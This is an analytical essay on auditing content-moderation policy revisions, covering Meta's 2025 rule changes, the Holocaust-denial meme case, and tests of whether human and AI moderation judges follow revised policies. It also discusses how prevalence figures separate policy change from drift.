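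The offer of reinstatement didn't make the old terminations wrong if moderators had correctly applied the policy in force at the time. An auditor who counted every reinstatement as an overturned mistake would greatly underestimate those moderators' accuracy.

Fuller allowed for retroactive changes that relieve people of a burden. He imagined a state that requires a special stamp on every marriage certificate and then fails to print enough stamps. A later law that makes the unstamped marriages valid is retroactive, but it repairs a failure and punishes nobody. YouTube's offer similarly helps people who were burdened by an old rule, although that rule had worked as intended and the company had simply stopped wanting it.

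### What an auditor can check

Records can settle some of the seven conditions almost completely, while others depend on judgments that reasonable auditors will make differently.

| Condition | What records can show | What still needs judgment | January 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who approved the revision and under what powers | Whether outside pressure in effect made the decision | Formally met, with a charge of capture |
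| Publication | When each version appeared, and in which languages | Whether unpublished guidance changes the rule's meaning | Mostly met, but training material stayed internal |
| Stated reasons | What the company said, and when | Whether the reasons were genuine and sufficient | Met, though the error rate doesn't support the looser rules |
| Regular procedure | Minutes, consultations and dated assessments | Whether there was good cause for haste | Poorly met on the public record |
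| Clarity | How often trained moderators disagree about the same posts | How much disagreement is acceptable | Mixed |
| No punishment for past conduct | The dates of the post, the revision and the penalty | Whether the old rule already banned the post | Little risk, since most changes loosened the rules |
| A way to contest | Which channels existed and how the company replied | Whether advice without a veto is enough | Weak |

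Outsiders often can't get the records. Meta doesn't log changes to its internal guidance, so there may be no record of even when a change was made. A company that wants others to trust its revisions can easily fix this by saving each version with its date, the names of those who approved it and their reasons.

The most useful missing document for the January 2025 revision is the risk assessment that Meta says it made before the announcement. If it were detailed and predated Carr's letter, both the Board's criticism and the charge of capture would be much weaker. If it were a page written in the first week of January, both would be stronger. In either case, an auditor could not determine from it whether Facebook should allow people to call immigrants thieves.

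## Whether human moderators and AI judges follow a revised policy

After a company revises a rule, its moderators have to learn of the change, understand it and apply it. Until they do, some of their verdicts will still follow the old policy. A possible example is an Instagram meme that showed Squidward from SpongeBob SquarePants and disputed the number of Holocaust victims. Human reviewers judged it both before and after Meta banned Holocaust denial in October 2020.

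### Two verdicts on the Squidward post

Users reported the meme for hate speech four times before the ban and twice after it. According to the Oversight Board, only two of these six reports reached a human reviewer. One reviewer allowed the post on October 7, 2020, five days before the ban, and another allowed it on May 25, 2023, more than two and a half years after it. Automated systems handled the other four reports, either finding no violation or closing the report without a review. They also closed a user's appeal against the 2023 verdict.

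According to Meta, only the 2023 verdict was wrong. The company told the Board that the meme contained nothing else that the earlier rules prohibited, so the reviewer in 2020 had been right to allow it. The reviewer in 2023 also allowed it, but by then the revised policy prohibited it.

The Board thought both reviewers were wrong. It argued that denying the Holocaust through a cartoon meme inherently mocks the victims, which the older rule on hate crimes already prohibited. If so, the revision did not change the correct verdict on this post, and the 2023 verdict was wrong under both the old policy and the new one.

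| Reading of the old policy | Correct verdict on October 7, 2020 | Correct verdict on May 25, 2023 | What the 2023 "allow" was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: it permitted Holocaust denial on its own | Allow | Remove | Possibly a stale verdict |
| Oversight Board: it already prohibited this meme | Remove | Remove | An error under either policy |

Even on Meta's reading, the 2023 verdict was stale only if the reviewer did not know about the ban. The reviewer may instead have known about it and mistaken the meme for satire, which Meta allows if a post mocks the offensive claim. The user who posted the meme later told the Board that it was a parody of far-right beliefs, but the Board found no sign of this in the post, and the user had insisted in the comments that the claims were "real history".

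The reviewer may also have thought that disputing the number of victims was not denial. Meta's *Holocaust Denial Post* (2024) defines denial to include minimizing that number, but the public rule in force in May 2023 mentioned only "Holocaust denial". Or the reviewer may have made a careless mistake. More training on the ban would help with the first of these problems but not necessarily with the others.

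### What Meta's records left out

Nobody can now tell why the reviewer allowed the post, because Meta does not require front-line reviewers to record why they allow posts. They do label the type of violation when they remove one. Stale verdicts are therefore harder to find after a company tightens a rule, when they are all decisions to allow posts, than after it loosens one, when they are labeled removals.

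The labels are also coarse. Reviewers could mark a post as "hate speech" but not as "Holocaust denial", and when the Oversight Board asked how effectively Meta was removing Holocaust denial, the company had no data. An auditor who compared hate speech removals before and after October 2020 would not have learned how many resulted from the ban.

The Board asked for finer labels. Meta replied that it uses one label for all harmful stereotypes because this improves its classifiers, the automated systems that sort posts into categories. That is a reasonable way to train a classifier, but Meta could still keep a more specific label for audits and merge the labels for training. Meta did promise to analyze how accurately it enforced the rule on Holocaust denial in a selection of markets, and to share the results with the Board.

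If the reviewer had left a note saying that the internal guidance permitted disputes about numbers, an auditor would have needed the guidance as it stood in May 2023. Since Meta does not log changes to its guidance, outsiders can't determine whether a moderator followed outdated instructions or departed from current ones.

Existing records can be misleading. Meta told the Board that its "COVID-19 automation policies" had closed the appeal in May 2023, and the Board criticized the company for continuing emergency measures for so long. Meta later explained that it had changed how the automation worked but kept the old internal name, which would have been technically difficult to replace. It acknowledged that its answers could have been clearer.

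The Board also commissioned a study of public posts, which found a marked decline since October 2020 in content that used terms such as "Holohoax". Moderators who followed the new ban may have contributed to the decline. But the study also found that users were replacing vowels with symbols and spreading denial through memes and cartoons, so some had probably changed their vocabulary but not their message. Counts of posts that contain a term don't measure how moderators would judge posts that avoid it.

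The Board believes a company that changes its policy must promptly update its training material and classifiers and check whether the updates worked.

### A training example that Meta called a mistake

Guidance can also change verdicts in ways the rule-makers did not intend. In January 2025, Meta told reviewers in training material that a slur for transgender people was no longer on its slur list, and gave three examples of posts they should now allow that contained the word. One was a remark about a photograph of a 17-year-old girl. After The Intercept published the examples, Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone said the company had meant this one as an example of what it would not allow.

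A moderator who followed the material before Meta corrected it would have allowed such a post. Meta's managers had decided to take the word off the list, but if Stone was right, they had not decided to permit this use of it. The new verdict would then have come from an error by whoever prepared the material, and it would not have been a legitimate change, because nobody with the authority to permit such posts had done so. The moderator would still have applied the latest instructions correctly, so the verdict would not have been stale or a sign of bad judgment.

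Quality checks might not catch this kind of error. If the second reviewers had learned the rules from the same material, they would have confirmed the verdict.

Stone's explanation is plausible but hard to check. Another of the three examples was a demand to get transgender students out of a school, beneath a photograph of high school students. The Intercept reported no correction to that one, so moderators had to work out why the two examples differed. Meta may also have changed its mind after the publicity and presented the new decision as a correction. Dated drafts of the training material could settle the question.

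### AI judges that read the policy

A company with thousands of moderators has to retrain all of them after a revision. An AI judge that reads the policy each time it judges a post seems not to need retraining, because the company can edit the text and the next verdict should reflect the change. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) calls this approach "policy-as-prompt" and argues that it is slower than it looks, because people still have to write, evaluate and test the new instructions before using them. The policy is also often only one layer in a stack of instructions, and the model is supposed to follow it only where it agrees with the layers above. A higher instruction could therefore override a new rule even if the platform revised its policy correctly.

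An AI judge may keep reaching the old verdict because nobody has given it the new policy, or it may have the new policy and still not follow it. Tests need to distinguish these failures, because the company can fix the first by sending the judge the new policy, but the second requires a better judge.

### A simulated revision at Xiaohongshu

Lu and colleagues tested several AI judges on the Xiaohongshu posts about hostility between men and women, of which a revision had changed the labels of 10,000 out of 50,000. The revision was a simulation and not one that the platform had put into force. Content-safety experts wrote four exemptions, and posts that met one of them moved to a lower level of risk:

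- expressions of feeling without hostility, such as regret over a missed relationship
- constructive views, such as advice on how men and women can resolve problems amicably
- legal or safety information that does not refer to real events or controversies
- factual accounts of one individual that do not generalize to a whole gender

The researchers' own system, CaseLaw, judges a post by comparing it with earlier ones:

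1. A model called NoteCap writes a structured description of the post and keeps the most revealing phrases word for word.
2. A second model turns the description into a list of numbers, in such a way that similar posts get similar numbers.
3. The system finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000.
4. Each of these cases votes for its own label if it is similar enough to the new post.
5. The label with the most votes becomes the verdict. If no case is similar enough, the post goes to a human.

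After a revision, moderators search the library for cases that the new rule affects and relabel them. They do not retrain either model. In the formula from the first section, the labels in the library belong to p, while the models and the voting procedure belong to r.

The table gives precision and recall, averaged over the four levels of risk. Precision is the share of the posts a judge assigns to a level that actually belong there, and recall is the share of the posts belonging to a level that the judge assigns to it.

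| Judge | Precision / recall before (%) | Precision / recall after (%) | Update after the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6 / 83.9 | 82.9 / 82.8 | Relabeled the affected cases |
| Class-RAG, a fine-tuned classifier that also looks up examples | 79.5 / 78.6 | 66.0 / 66.1 | None reported, though its library is editable |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2 / 76.6 | 65.1 / 65.6 | No retraining reported |
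| Model with examples from a fixed library | 64.9 / 64.9 | 54.1 / 53.8 | Old examples kept on purpose |
| Model with policy information but no examples | 49.8 / 49.8 | 45.9 / 46.1 | Unclear whether it received the exemptions |

CaseLaw lost less than two points, while the fine-tuned model and Class-RAG each lost 11 to 14. But this comparison is fair only if all the judges could learn the new rule. Lu and colleagues relabeled CaseLaw's cases and deliberately kept the old examples in the fixed library. They do not report retraining the fine-tuned model or updating Class-RAG's examples.

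A rough calculation suggests that they did neither. Suppose that a judge was right on a share *a* of posts before the revision and that none of its verdicts changed afterwards. It would still be right on the same share of the 80 percent of posts whose labels stayed the same. On the relabeled 20 percent, it could be right only where its old verdict had been wrong and happened to match the new label. Its new accuracy would therefore lie in this range:

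0.8*a* ≤ new accuracy ≤ 0.8*a* + 0.2(1 − *a*)

For the fine-tuned model, *a* was about 0.77, so it would be expected to score about 0.61 to 0.66 if it had learned nothing about the exemptions. Its average recall after the revision was 0.656. Class-RAG also scored within the range expected for a judge that had learned nothing about them. CaseLaw's range would have been 0.67 to 0.70, but it scored 0.83, so it must have changed many verdicts correctly. If it did as well as before on the posts with unchanged labels, it was right on about 78 percent of the relabeled ones. These are estimates because average recall is not quite the same as accuracy.

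The results are therefore good evidence that relabeling the library works, but weak evidence that it works better than retraining. A fairer test would train the fine-tuned model on the new labels and compare accuracy and cost. CaseLaw might still be cheaper, since moderators have to relabel only the affected cases.

Lu and colleagues also do not give separate scores for the relabeled posts and the others. Every exemption lowered the level of risk, so a judge that had simply become more lenient would have matched some of the new labels by accident. It would also have made new mistakes on posts that met no exemption, which separate scores would have shown.

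CaseLaw can also be partly out of date. If moderators fail to find an affected case, it keeps its old label and continues to push verdicts toward the old policy. The system could then apply an exemption to some posts but not to others that resemble that case. Lu and colleagues keep dated versions of the label changes and lists of the affected cases, which an auditor could use to trace an outdated verdict to the cases behind it. Meta's records on the Squidward post did not allow this.

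### Models built to follow a supplied policy

A model trained on one platform's past decisions can learn what hate speech usually looks like without learning to apply a written rule. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method meant to prevent this. The model, also called CoPE, receives a policy and a post and outputs 1 if the post falls under the policy and 0 if it doesn't. In its training data, the same post appears with different policies and opposite labels, so the model can't get both labels right from the post alone. For example, a broad policy might prohibit subtle slights against many groups, while a narrow one prohibits only threats of violence against a few.

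The researchers wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or looser versions of it for each of seven subjects, including hate speech, harassment and drug sales. For some subjects they also slightly changed individual definitions, for example by removing one group from the list of protected groups. These edits resemble real revisions, such as Meta's transfer of theft from Tier 1 to Tier 2, in that they reverse the verdict on some posts but not on most others.

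The method works only if each policy gives a clear answer. To check this, the researchers had a language model paraphrase each policy and an automated tool label the same posts under both wordings. They examined the posts that received different labels and revised the policy until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 score above 0.9. The F1 score combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

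Chakrabarti and colleagues then tested CoPE on posts and policies that it had not seen in training. For hate speech, its F1 score was 91 percent, compared with 87 percent for GPT-4o, a much larger model from OpenAI. Both models scored 88 percent for self-harm. For harassment, CoPE's weakest subject, it scored 73 percent and GPT-4o scored 30 percent. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the comparison is weak evidence about the best current ones. The scores suggest that CoPE can apply an unfamiliar policy, but they combine verdicts under many policies, so they don't measure how often CoPE reverses its verdict on a particular post when the policy requires it.

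CoPE's training also left out rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended, so it did not cover rules like those on COVID-19 and election fraud, or the satire exception that may have confused the reviewer of the Squidward post.

OpenAI took a different approach with gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download. They read a policy and write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the models applied several policies to the same text and had to give the correct label under every one. The larger model succeeded on 46.3 percent of the texts and the smaller one on 43.6 percent, compared with 32.5 percent for the general-purpose model from which OpenAI had developed the larger one and 52.2 percent for OpenAI's internal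 moderation model.

These figures look low partly because a single mistake makes the whole answer count as wrong. If each text came with five policies and the mistakes were independent, a model that was right 86 percent of the time under each policy would score about 47 percent. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so the actual accuracy under each policy is unknown. The test also combined different policies and did not compare an old version of a policy with a new one.

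In another test, OpenAI used posts that it had labeled for a 2022 paper and adapted one of its current policies to account for changes since then. When a judge reads its policy, a tester with only old labels can supply a policy that matches them instead of asking people to relabel every post.

OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A platform may therefore have to choose between a classifier that is more accurate under today's policy and a model it can update by editing text. Unlike Meta's reviewers, who left no reasons for allowing a post, gpt-oss-safeguard always gives reasons. But OpenAI also warns that this written reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was asked to apply, so an auditor can't take it as proof that the model followed the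 new rule.

### More detail about the same rules

In their September 2026 study of Bluesky, Majumdar and colleagues also gave AI models a policy to read. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.5, reached an F1 score of 0.60 on a random sample of posts, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. Bluesky's system was right whenever it flagged a post in the sample, but it found only 12 percent of the violations. Only about 27 of the 1,000 posts broke the rules, so a few different verdicts could change these scores considerably.

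The study varied the amount of policy detail but did not reverse any rule. A fuller explanation of the same policy should change the verdict on few posts, so the models' stable verdicts are not evidence that the models would follow a revision. Majumdar and colleagues call the effect of policy changes on the models' verdicts an open question.

Their results for Llama Guard, a safety model that Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, are more relevant to revisions. Its F1 score on the random sample was 0.14 with its own list and 0.24 when the researchers supplied Bluesky's policy. The general-purpose model that Meta had built it from scored 0.44 with the same policy. Training on a fixed list apparently made the model worse at applying a different policy.

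The researchers also asked two models to cite the rules behind their verdicts on posts that Bluesky had moderated. Between them, the models left 40 percent of the 177 rules uncited. If Bluesky revised one of those rules, the models' verdicts on these posts might not change, either because the models overlooked the rule or because none of the posts involved it. Testing whether a judge follows a revision requires posts that should get different verdicts under the old and new rules.

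### Verdicts that should have changed

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 265 images paired with different policies, so that almost every image is acceptable under some policies and prohibited under others. For example, a policy for medical education may permit an image of a naked body that a strict family policy prohibits. When two policies disagree about an image, a model gets credit for the pair only if both of its verdicts are correct, so it gets none if it gives the same verdict both times.

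| Model | Score on pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B, the researchers' own model | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 1.6 |

The researchers published these results in July 2026, and newer models may do better. A model can score much higher on individual verdicts than on following policy changes. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, another model built for safety checks, had an F1 score of 59.2 percent on individual verdicts but only 3.2 percent on pairs. It often recognized a risky image but hardly ever changed its verdict when the policy changed.

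PolicyShiftGuard learned from pairs as well. During part of its training, it incurred this penalty:

penalty = max(0, m − [s(block) − s(permit)])

Here s(block) and s(permit) are the model's scores for "unsafe" under the policies that prohibit and permit the image, respectively, and m is a required margin. The penalty is zero only if s(block) exceeds s(permit) by at least m. A model that ignores the policy gives the same score twice and receives the full penalty. When Song and colleagues removed the penalty, the larger model's average F1 score fell from 76.9 to 59.2 percent, even though it had trained on the same additional examples. Like CoPE, the model seems to have benefited from training on the same item under conflicting rules.

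Researchers can also delete a rule and see whether the verdict changes. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, gave models a list of rules and a text that broke at least one of them, then removed only the broken rules, so the correct verdict changed from "unsafe" to "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict accordingly in 64 percent of cases, and in 82 percent when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, a model designed to apply user-supplied rules, did so in only 36 percent. The models also changed some verdicts when the researchers only reordered the rules, which should have made no difference.

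Li and colleagues then built their own model, LPG, which has to name the broken rule whenever it calls a text unsafe. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports the same deletion test on LPG. Of 182 texts that LPG had called unsafe, it changed its verdict on only 44.5 percent after the broken rule was deleted. Yet it had named the correct rule in more than 90 percent of cases while the rule was still on the list. LPG could therefore often identify the right rule without its verdict depending on that rule. An auditor who checked only the citations would conclude that the model was applying the policy, and would overestimate the effect of a revision.

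After a policy revision, an unchanged verdict can be wrong. This is easy to miss because people usually take consistency as a sign of good judgment, and comparing a judge with its snapshot can reinforce that assumption by drawing attention to the verdicts that changed. In the Xiaohongshu test, a judge that was perfect before the revision and still agreed with its snapshot on every post would have given 10,000 stale verdicts. An auditor who looked only for changes would have found none of them.

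## Separating the effect of a revision from drift and noise

Platforms publish figures on how much forbidden content people see, and these figures depend on the policy as well as the content. YouTube publishes the violative view rate, the percentage of views that go to videos that break its rules. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* explains that the company samples views each quarter, excludes spam, and asks reviewers which of the videos violate its guidelines. The rate was 0.63 to 0.72 percent in the last quarter of 2017 and 0.08 to 0.09 percent in the last quarter of 2024.

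Suppose that 17 of every 10,000 views go to forbidden videos, and YouTube then bans a type of video that accounts for another 3. The violative view rate, which is the share of views that go to forbidden videos, rises from 0.17 to 0.20 percent, although people are watching the same videos as before. It falls again as YouTube's systems learn to find the newly banned videos. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* warns that the rate may "temporarily go up" for this reason after a policy update. Loosening a rule should lower the rate at once.

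Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, uses a similar measure called prevalence. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, define it in this way:

prevalence = (sum of views × label) / (sum of views)

The label is 1 if a post violates the policy in effect on that day and 0 if it does not. Prevalence can therefore change because people see different posts, the policy has changed, or the judges label differently.

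Readers often can't tell from the published numbers which of these happened. YouTube's rate fell by about half in the third quarter of 2021, from 0.19–0.21 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent. Google calculates each quarter's figure with the method it was using at the time, so a change of method could have contributed, as could new rules or better removal systems. A real revision may also not show up in the rate. When YouTube ended its ban on fraud claims about past US elections in June 2023, the rate should have fallen slightly, but it went from 0.09–0.10 percent that quarter to 0.10–0.11 percent in the next.

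### Figures that moved because the reviewers did

Meta has repeatedly traced increases in its prevalence figures to its reviewers. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, the reported prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this to better reviewer training and changes in workflow, which affect how reviewers label the samples. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the same explanation for most of the increases it reports. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes an apparent increase in nudity on Instagram to improved measurement and says that people did not see more of it. If the rules stayed the same, these were cases of drift, even though Meta considers the new labels more accurate.

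Meta also announced in March 2026 that its next reports would use AI tools to measure prevalence. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) then showed nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credited language models that had closed gaps in enforcement. That explanation may be right, but if AI tools also labeled the later sample, part of the decline could have come from the change of judge. Meta could find out by having the old and new judges label the same sample.

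Companies sometimes recalculate old figures after a revision. In 2020 Facebook stopped counting "cruel and insensitive content" as hate speech and adjusted its figures on hate speech removals and appeals for the three previous quarters, according to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024). This makes the quarters comparable, but it requires labels detailed enough to show which old removals belong in the new category. Later that year, Facebook clarified its nudity rule for certain images and restored some posts, which changed its published figures for the third quarter. As with the channels that YouTube let return, the original removals were not necessarily moderators' mistakes.

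### The dispute over comments on Facebook

An outsider can keep the standard fixed by applying one policy to content from before and after a revision. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, did this in a report published on June 9, 2026, and concluded that abuse of American politicians on Facebook had increased sharply after Meta's January 2025 revision. WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed* (2026) describes the method. The researchers chose the 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats in the House of Representatives with the most Facebook followers, and collected nearly 8 million comments on their posts from the six months before and after the changes. An AI system picked out the comments that probably violated Meta's current policies.

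| Type of comment | Six months before | Six months after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 | 4.3 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 |

Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen After Meta Cuts Back* also reports that the researchers' count of threats against President Trump rose from 800 to 1,900.

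Meta replied that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025". It added that it couldn't address the report's claims because it had not received the report in advance, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026).

The two sides used different standards. CCDH judged both periods by the rules Meta adopted in January 2025, so the rule change cannot explain the increase. A comment calling immigrants thieves should have counted in neither period, because those rules allow it. Meta's figure comes from reviewers who label a sample of content that people have seen under the company's own hate speech policies. Kantor (2020) described this method in *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*, when Facebook first published the figure. If those reviewers apply the policy in force at the time, as their job suggests, Meta's figures for 2024 and 2025 rest on different rules.

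Meta's wording also does not establish how 2025 compared with 2024. The new policy was in force for all but the first six days of 2025, so a figure that stayed level "throughout 2025" indicates only that things did not get worse once the policy was in place. Meta's earlier *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) does compare the quarters before and after the revision. It reports that prevalence stayed largely the same between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, except for small increases in bullying and graphic violence on Facebook. But the revision had narrowed the rule on hateful conduct. If people had gone on seeing the same content, the figure for hateful conduct should have fallen a little, so a level figure could mask a small increase in content that was still forbidden.

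Both claims could be true, since they also rest on different measurements. CCDH counted comments on the pages of 100 American politicians, while Meta estimates a share of views across a whole platform. Abuse of politicians could therefore quadruple without visibly changing Meta's figure.

CCDH's count can also rise because people comment more. If the 8 million comments were split evenly between the two periods, the share that broke the rules rose from about 0.6 to 1.9 percent. If about 6.1 million came from the second period, the share did not rise at all. The researchers could collect only comments that were still online. Meta had been searching for violations more actively before January 2025 and had had more time to remove the older comments, so some of the increase may reflect less deletion rather than more abuse. CCDH blames reduced enforcement, which fits this explanation, but the count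 alone doesn't show how much more abuse people wrote.

Political events also matter. The first period included a presidential election and the second a change of government. *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech* (Christopher, November 2026) reports a similar study by the same group, now called the Center for Countering Digital Harm, which found that threats and wishes of harm against candidates on X had risen fivefold in the run-up to the midterm elections. Threats can evidently multiply within a few months as an election approaches, so a before-and-after comparison on one platform can't establish that a policy revision caused the change.

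Mistakes by the AI classifier are a weaker objection. They do matter when violations are rare, because harmless posts then provide many more opportunities for error. Dobi and colleagues write the measured prevalence as:

measured = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Here θ is the true prevalence, s is the share of violations that the judge finds, and f is the share of harmless posts that the judge wrongly flags. If θ and f are both 0.1 percent, about half of the flagged posts are harmless. If CCDH's classifier wrongly flagged harmless comments at the same rate in both periods, the relative increase would have looked smaller than it was. These mistakes could have produced a false increase only if the classifier made them at a higher rate in the later period.

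Counts of removals are even harder to interpret. Facebook removed 5.8 million items as hate speech in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025. When the commissioner at an Australian royal commission hearing in July 2026 asked Meta's policy director, Benjamin Good, for a plausible explanation of this 79 percent drop, he answered, "I truly don't know, and I don't want to speculate," The Jerusalem Post reported. Meta had loosened its rules, searched less for violations and required more certainty before removing content at about the same time, and each change would have reduced removals.

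### Four sets of verdicts on the same posts

CCDH held the standard fixed and let the comments vary. To find out whether an overseer has changed, an auditor has to hold the posts and known facts fixed and vary the other two inputs to a verdict, the policy and the judge. The snapshot and today's overseer each judge the posts under both the old policy and the new one. This requires a snapshot that can still be run.

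In the following invented example, they judge 1,000 posts. The table gives the number of posts that each of them removes.

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | 300 | 200 |
| Today's overseer | 290 | 160 |

Without the experiment, the company would know only that the overseer used to remove 300 such posts and now removes 160. The auditor can divide this change of −140 in two ways:

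- **Policy first.** The snapshot goes from 300 to 200 when it receives the new policy, and replacing it with today's overseer brings the number down to 160. The policy accounts for −100 and the overseer for −40.
- **Overseer first.** Under the old policy, replacing the snapshot with today's overseer changes the number from 300 to 290, and the new policy then brings it down to 160. The overseer accounts for −10 and the policy for −130.

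Both calculations are correct. They differ by 30 because today's overseer reads the new rule more leniently than the snapshot does, although the two nearly agree about the old rule. Statisticians call this an interaction:

interaction = (160 − 200) − (290 − 300) = −30

It is better to report three numbers: −100 for the policy as measured with the snapshot, −10 for the overseer under the old rule, and −30 for the interaction. An auditor who wanted only two could divide the interaction equally and report −115 for the policy and −25 for the overseer, but that would hide the most useful result, which is that nearly all of the disagreement concerns the new rule.

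The interaction does not show whether today's overseer or the snapshot reads the new rule correctly. Today's overseer may have learned from worked examples that the snapshot was not given, in which case the lenient reading could be what the company intended. Or someone may have influenced today's overseer in a way that only affects verdicts where the new rule leaves room for interpretation. To find out, the auditor can have the rule's writers judge the disputed posts without knowing which overseer reached which verdict. Paired labels like those from Xiaohongshu would provide such reference answers for both policies.

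### What a removal rate hides

Under the new policy, today's overseer removes 40 fewer posts than the snapshot, but the two disagree on 70 posts. The snapshot removes 55 that today's overseer allows, and today's overseer removes 15 that the snapshot allows. Comparing their removal rates shows only the net difference of 40.

We should expect noise to cause some disagreement. Suppose one overseer judges the 1,000 posts twice under the new policy, and about 20 verdicts change from "remove" to "allow" while another 20 change the other way. Noise alone would then produce about 40 disagreements but hardly change the removal rate.

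| Direction | Expected from noise | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| From "remove" to "allow" | 20 | 55 |
| From "allow" to "remove" | 20 | 15 |

The 15 changes towards "remove" are within what noise would produce, but the changes towards "allow" exceed the number expected from noise by about 35. If each of the 70 disagreements had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 100,000 trials. Chance is therefore not a reasonable explanation, and today's overseer has become more lenient under the new rule.

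Opposite changes can also cancel out completely. Suppose today's overseer had removed 200 posts under the new policy, as the snapshot did, but had allowed 50 attacks on one political party that the snapshot removed, and removed 50 harmless posts about the rival party that the snapshot allowed. The removal rate would be the same, with equally many changes in each direction. An auditor would find this bias only by looking at which posts received different verdicts.

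Repeating the test helps distinguish drift from noise, because noise tends to affect different borderline posts each time, while drift keeps affecting the same ones. If today's overseer allows a post in 19 of 20 runs and the snapshot allows it in only 2, something other than noise has changed the verdict. Running all four combinations 20 times on 1,000 posts takes 80,000 verdicts, which is practical with an AI model but hardly possible with people, who would also remember the posts.

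Pinterest repeats labels in a more limited way. When measured prevalence changes by more than a set amount from week to week, Dobi and colleagues' system relabels the same sampled posts. Experts then examine the violations that contributed most to the change before anyone accepts it as real. The researchers found that in many policy areas, daily changes had more to do with label quality and shifts in the topics people were viewing than with sampling error, and a larger sample would not correct labels from judges who misread the policy.

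The choice of posts also matters, because most posts are harmless under both policies and a random sample of 1,000 may contain only a handful that the revision affects. Pinterest samples posts with many views and a high risk score more often, then weights each post to correct for its chance of selection. In three policy areas, this made the share of violations in the sample 6 to 11 times as high as in a sample chosen by views alone. An auditor could use the same method to find more posts affected by a revision, for example by sampling posts that mention immigrants and crime more often. But some of the sample should still come from unrelated subjects, where verdicts should not have changed.

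### When one set of verdicts is missing

Often the auditor has no snapshot to run. A record of earlier verdicts includes the 300 removals under the old policy but not the 200 under the new one, because the new policy did not exist when the judges gave those verdicts. With only three of the four numbers, the auditor can divide the change in only one way, attributing −10 to the overseer and −130 to the policy. The policy's share then includes the interaction of −30. If someone had manipulated the overseer's reading of the new rule, the auditor would attribute the result to the revision.

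AI models can be unavailable too. A provider may withdraw an old model or update it without changing its name, so Pinterest uses fixed model versions where it can. A model that still runs may not be the version the auditor wants, but old records can help to identify it. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) tried to date an old version of OpenAI's moderation filter by running it on texts for which an earlier study had recorded results. The results matched, so they concluded that it was the version from July 2024.

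When the overseers are human moderators, their current verdicts under the old policy are the hardest to obtain reliably. A moderator who has spent six months allowing certain insults may find it hard to judge them by last year's rule. Suppose that in the example, today's moderators would remove 290 posts if they applied the old policy correctly, but the new rule influences them and they remove only 250. The auditor would then attribute −50 to the moderators and −90 to the policy. The total would still be −140, so the auditor could not detect the mistake from the figures.

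Before a revision takes effect, a company can train a randomly chosen half of its moderators on the new rule and have both halves judge the same posts in the same week. The difference between their verdicts estimates the effect of the revision, and no moderator has to apply the old rule after learning the new one. This comparison doesn't detect drift that affects everyone over the following year, so the company can also ask moderators to judge a set of posts soon after the training and again once they are unlikely to remember their answers.

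New facts can also be mistaken for a change in the judge. For example, a snapshot from April 2021 and today's overseer might apply the same rule to the claim that the coronavirus was man-made and still disagree because they have different information. The auditor should give both the same dated summary of the facts and tell them to rely on it. People and AI models may not be able to ignore what else they know, so it is safer to analyze posts separately if their verdicts depend on disputed or recent facts.

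### An audit with nothing but outputs

Outsiders usually can't choose the policy or the version of the judge, so they can only submit the same items repeatedly and watch for changes in the verdicts. Dai and colleagues built AI Watchman, a system that does this with AI models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. It tests whether the models refuse to repeat text about social issues. A refusal corresponds to a "remove" verdict and a full repetition to "allow".

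The researchers took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese internet. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on these topics and saved a fixed version of each, so that later edits could not affect the results. About every two weeks, their system asks each model to repeat every page. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused an average of 3.9 percent of requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2 percent, consistent with OpenAI's announcement that the newer model would refuse less.

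The system also found changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20 to 60 percent. GPT-5 showed no such increase. In the week of September 2, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from 0 to 20 percent, and shortly afterwards GPT-4.1's reached 30 percent.

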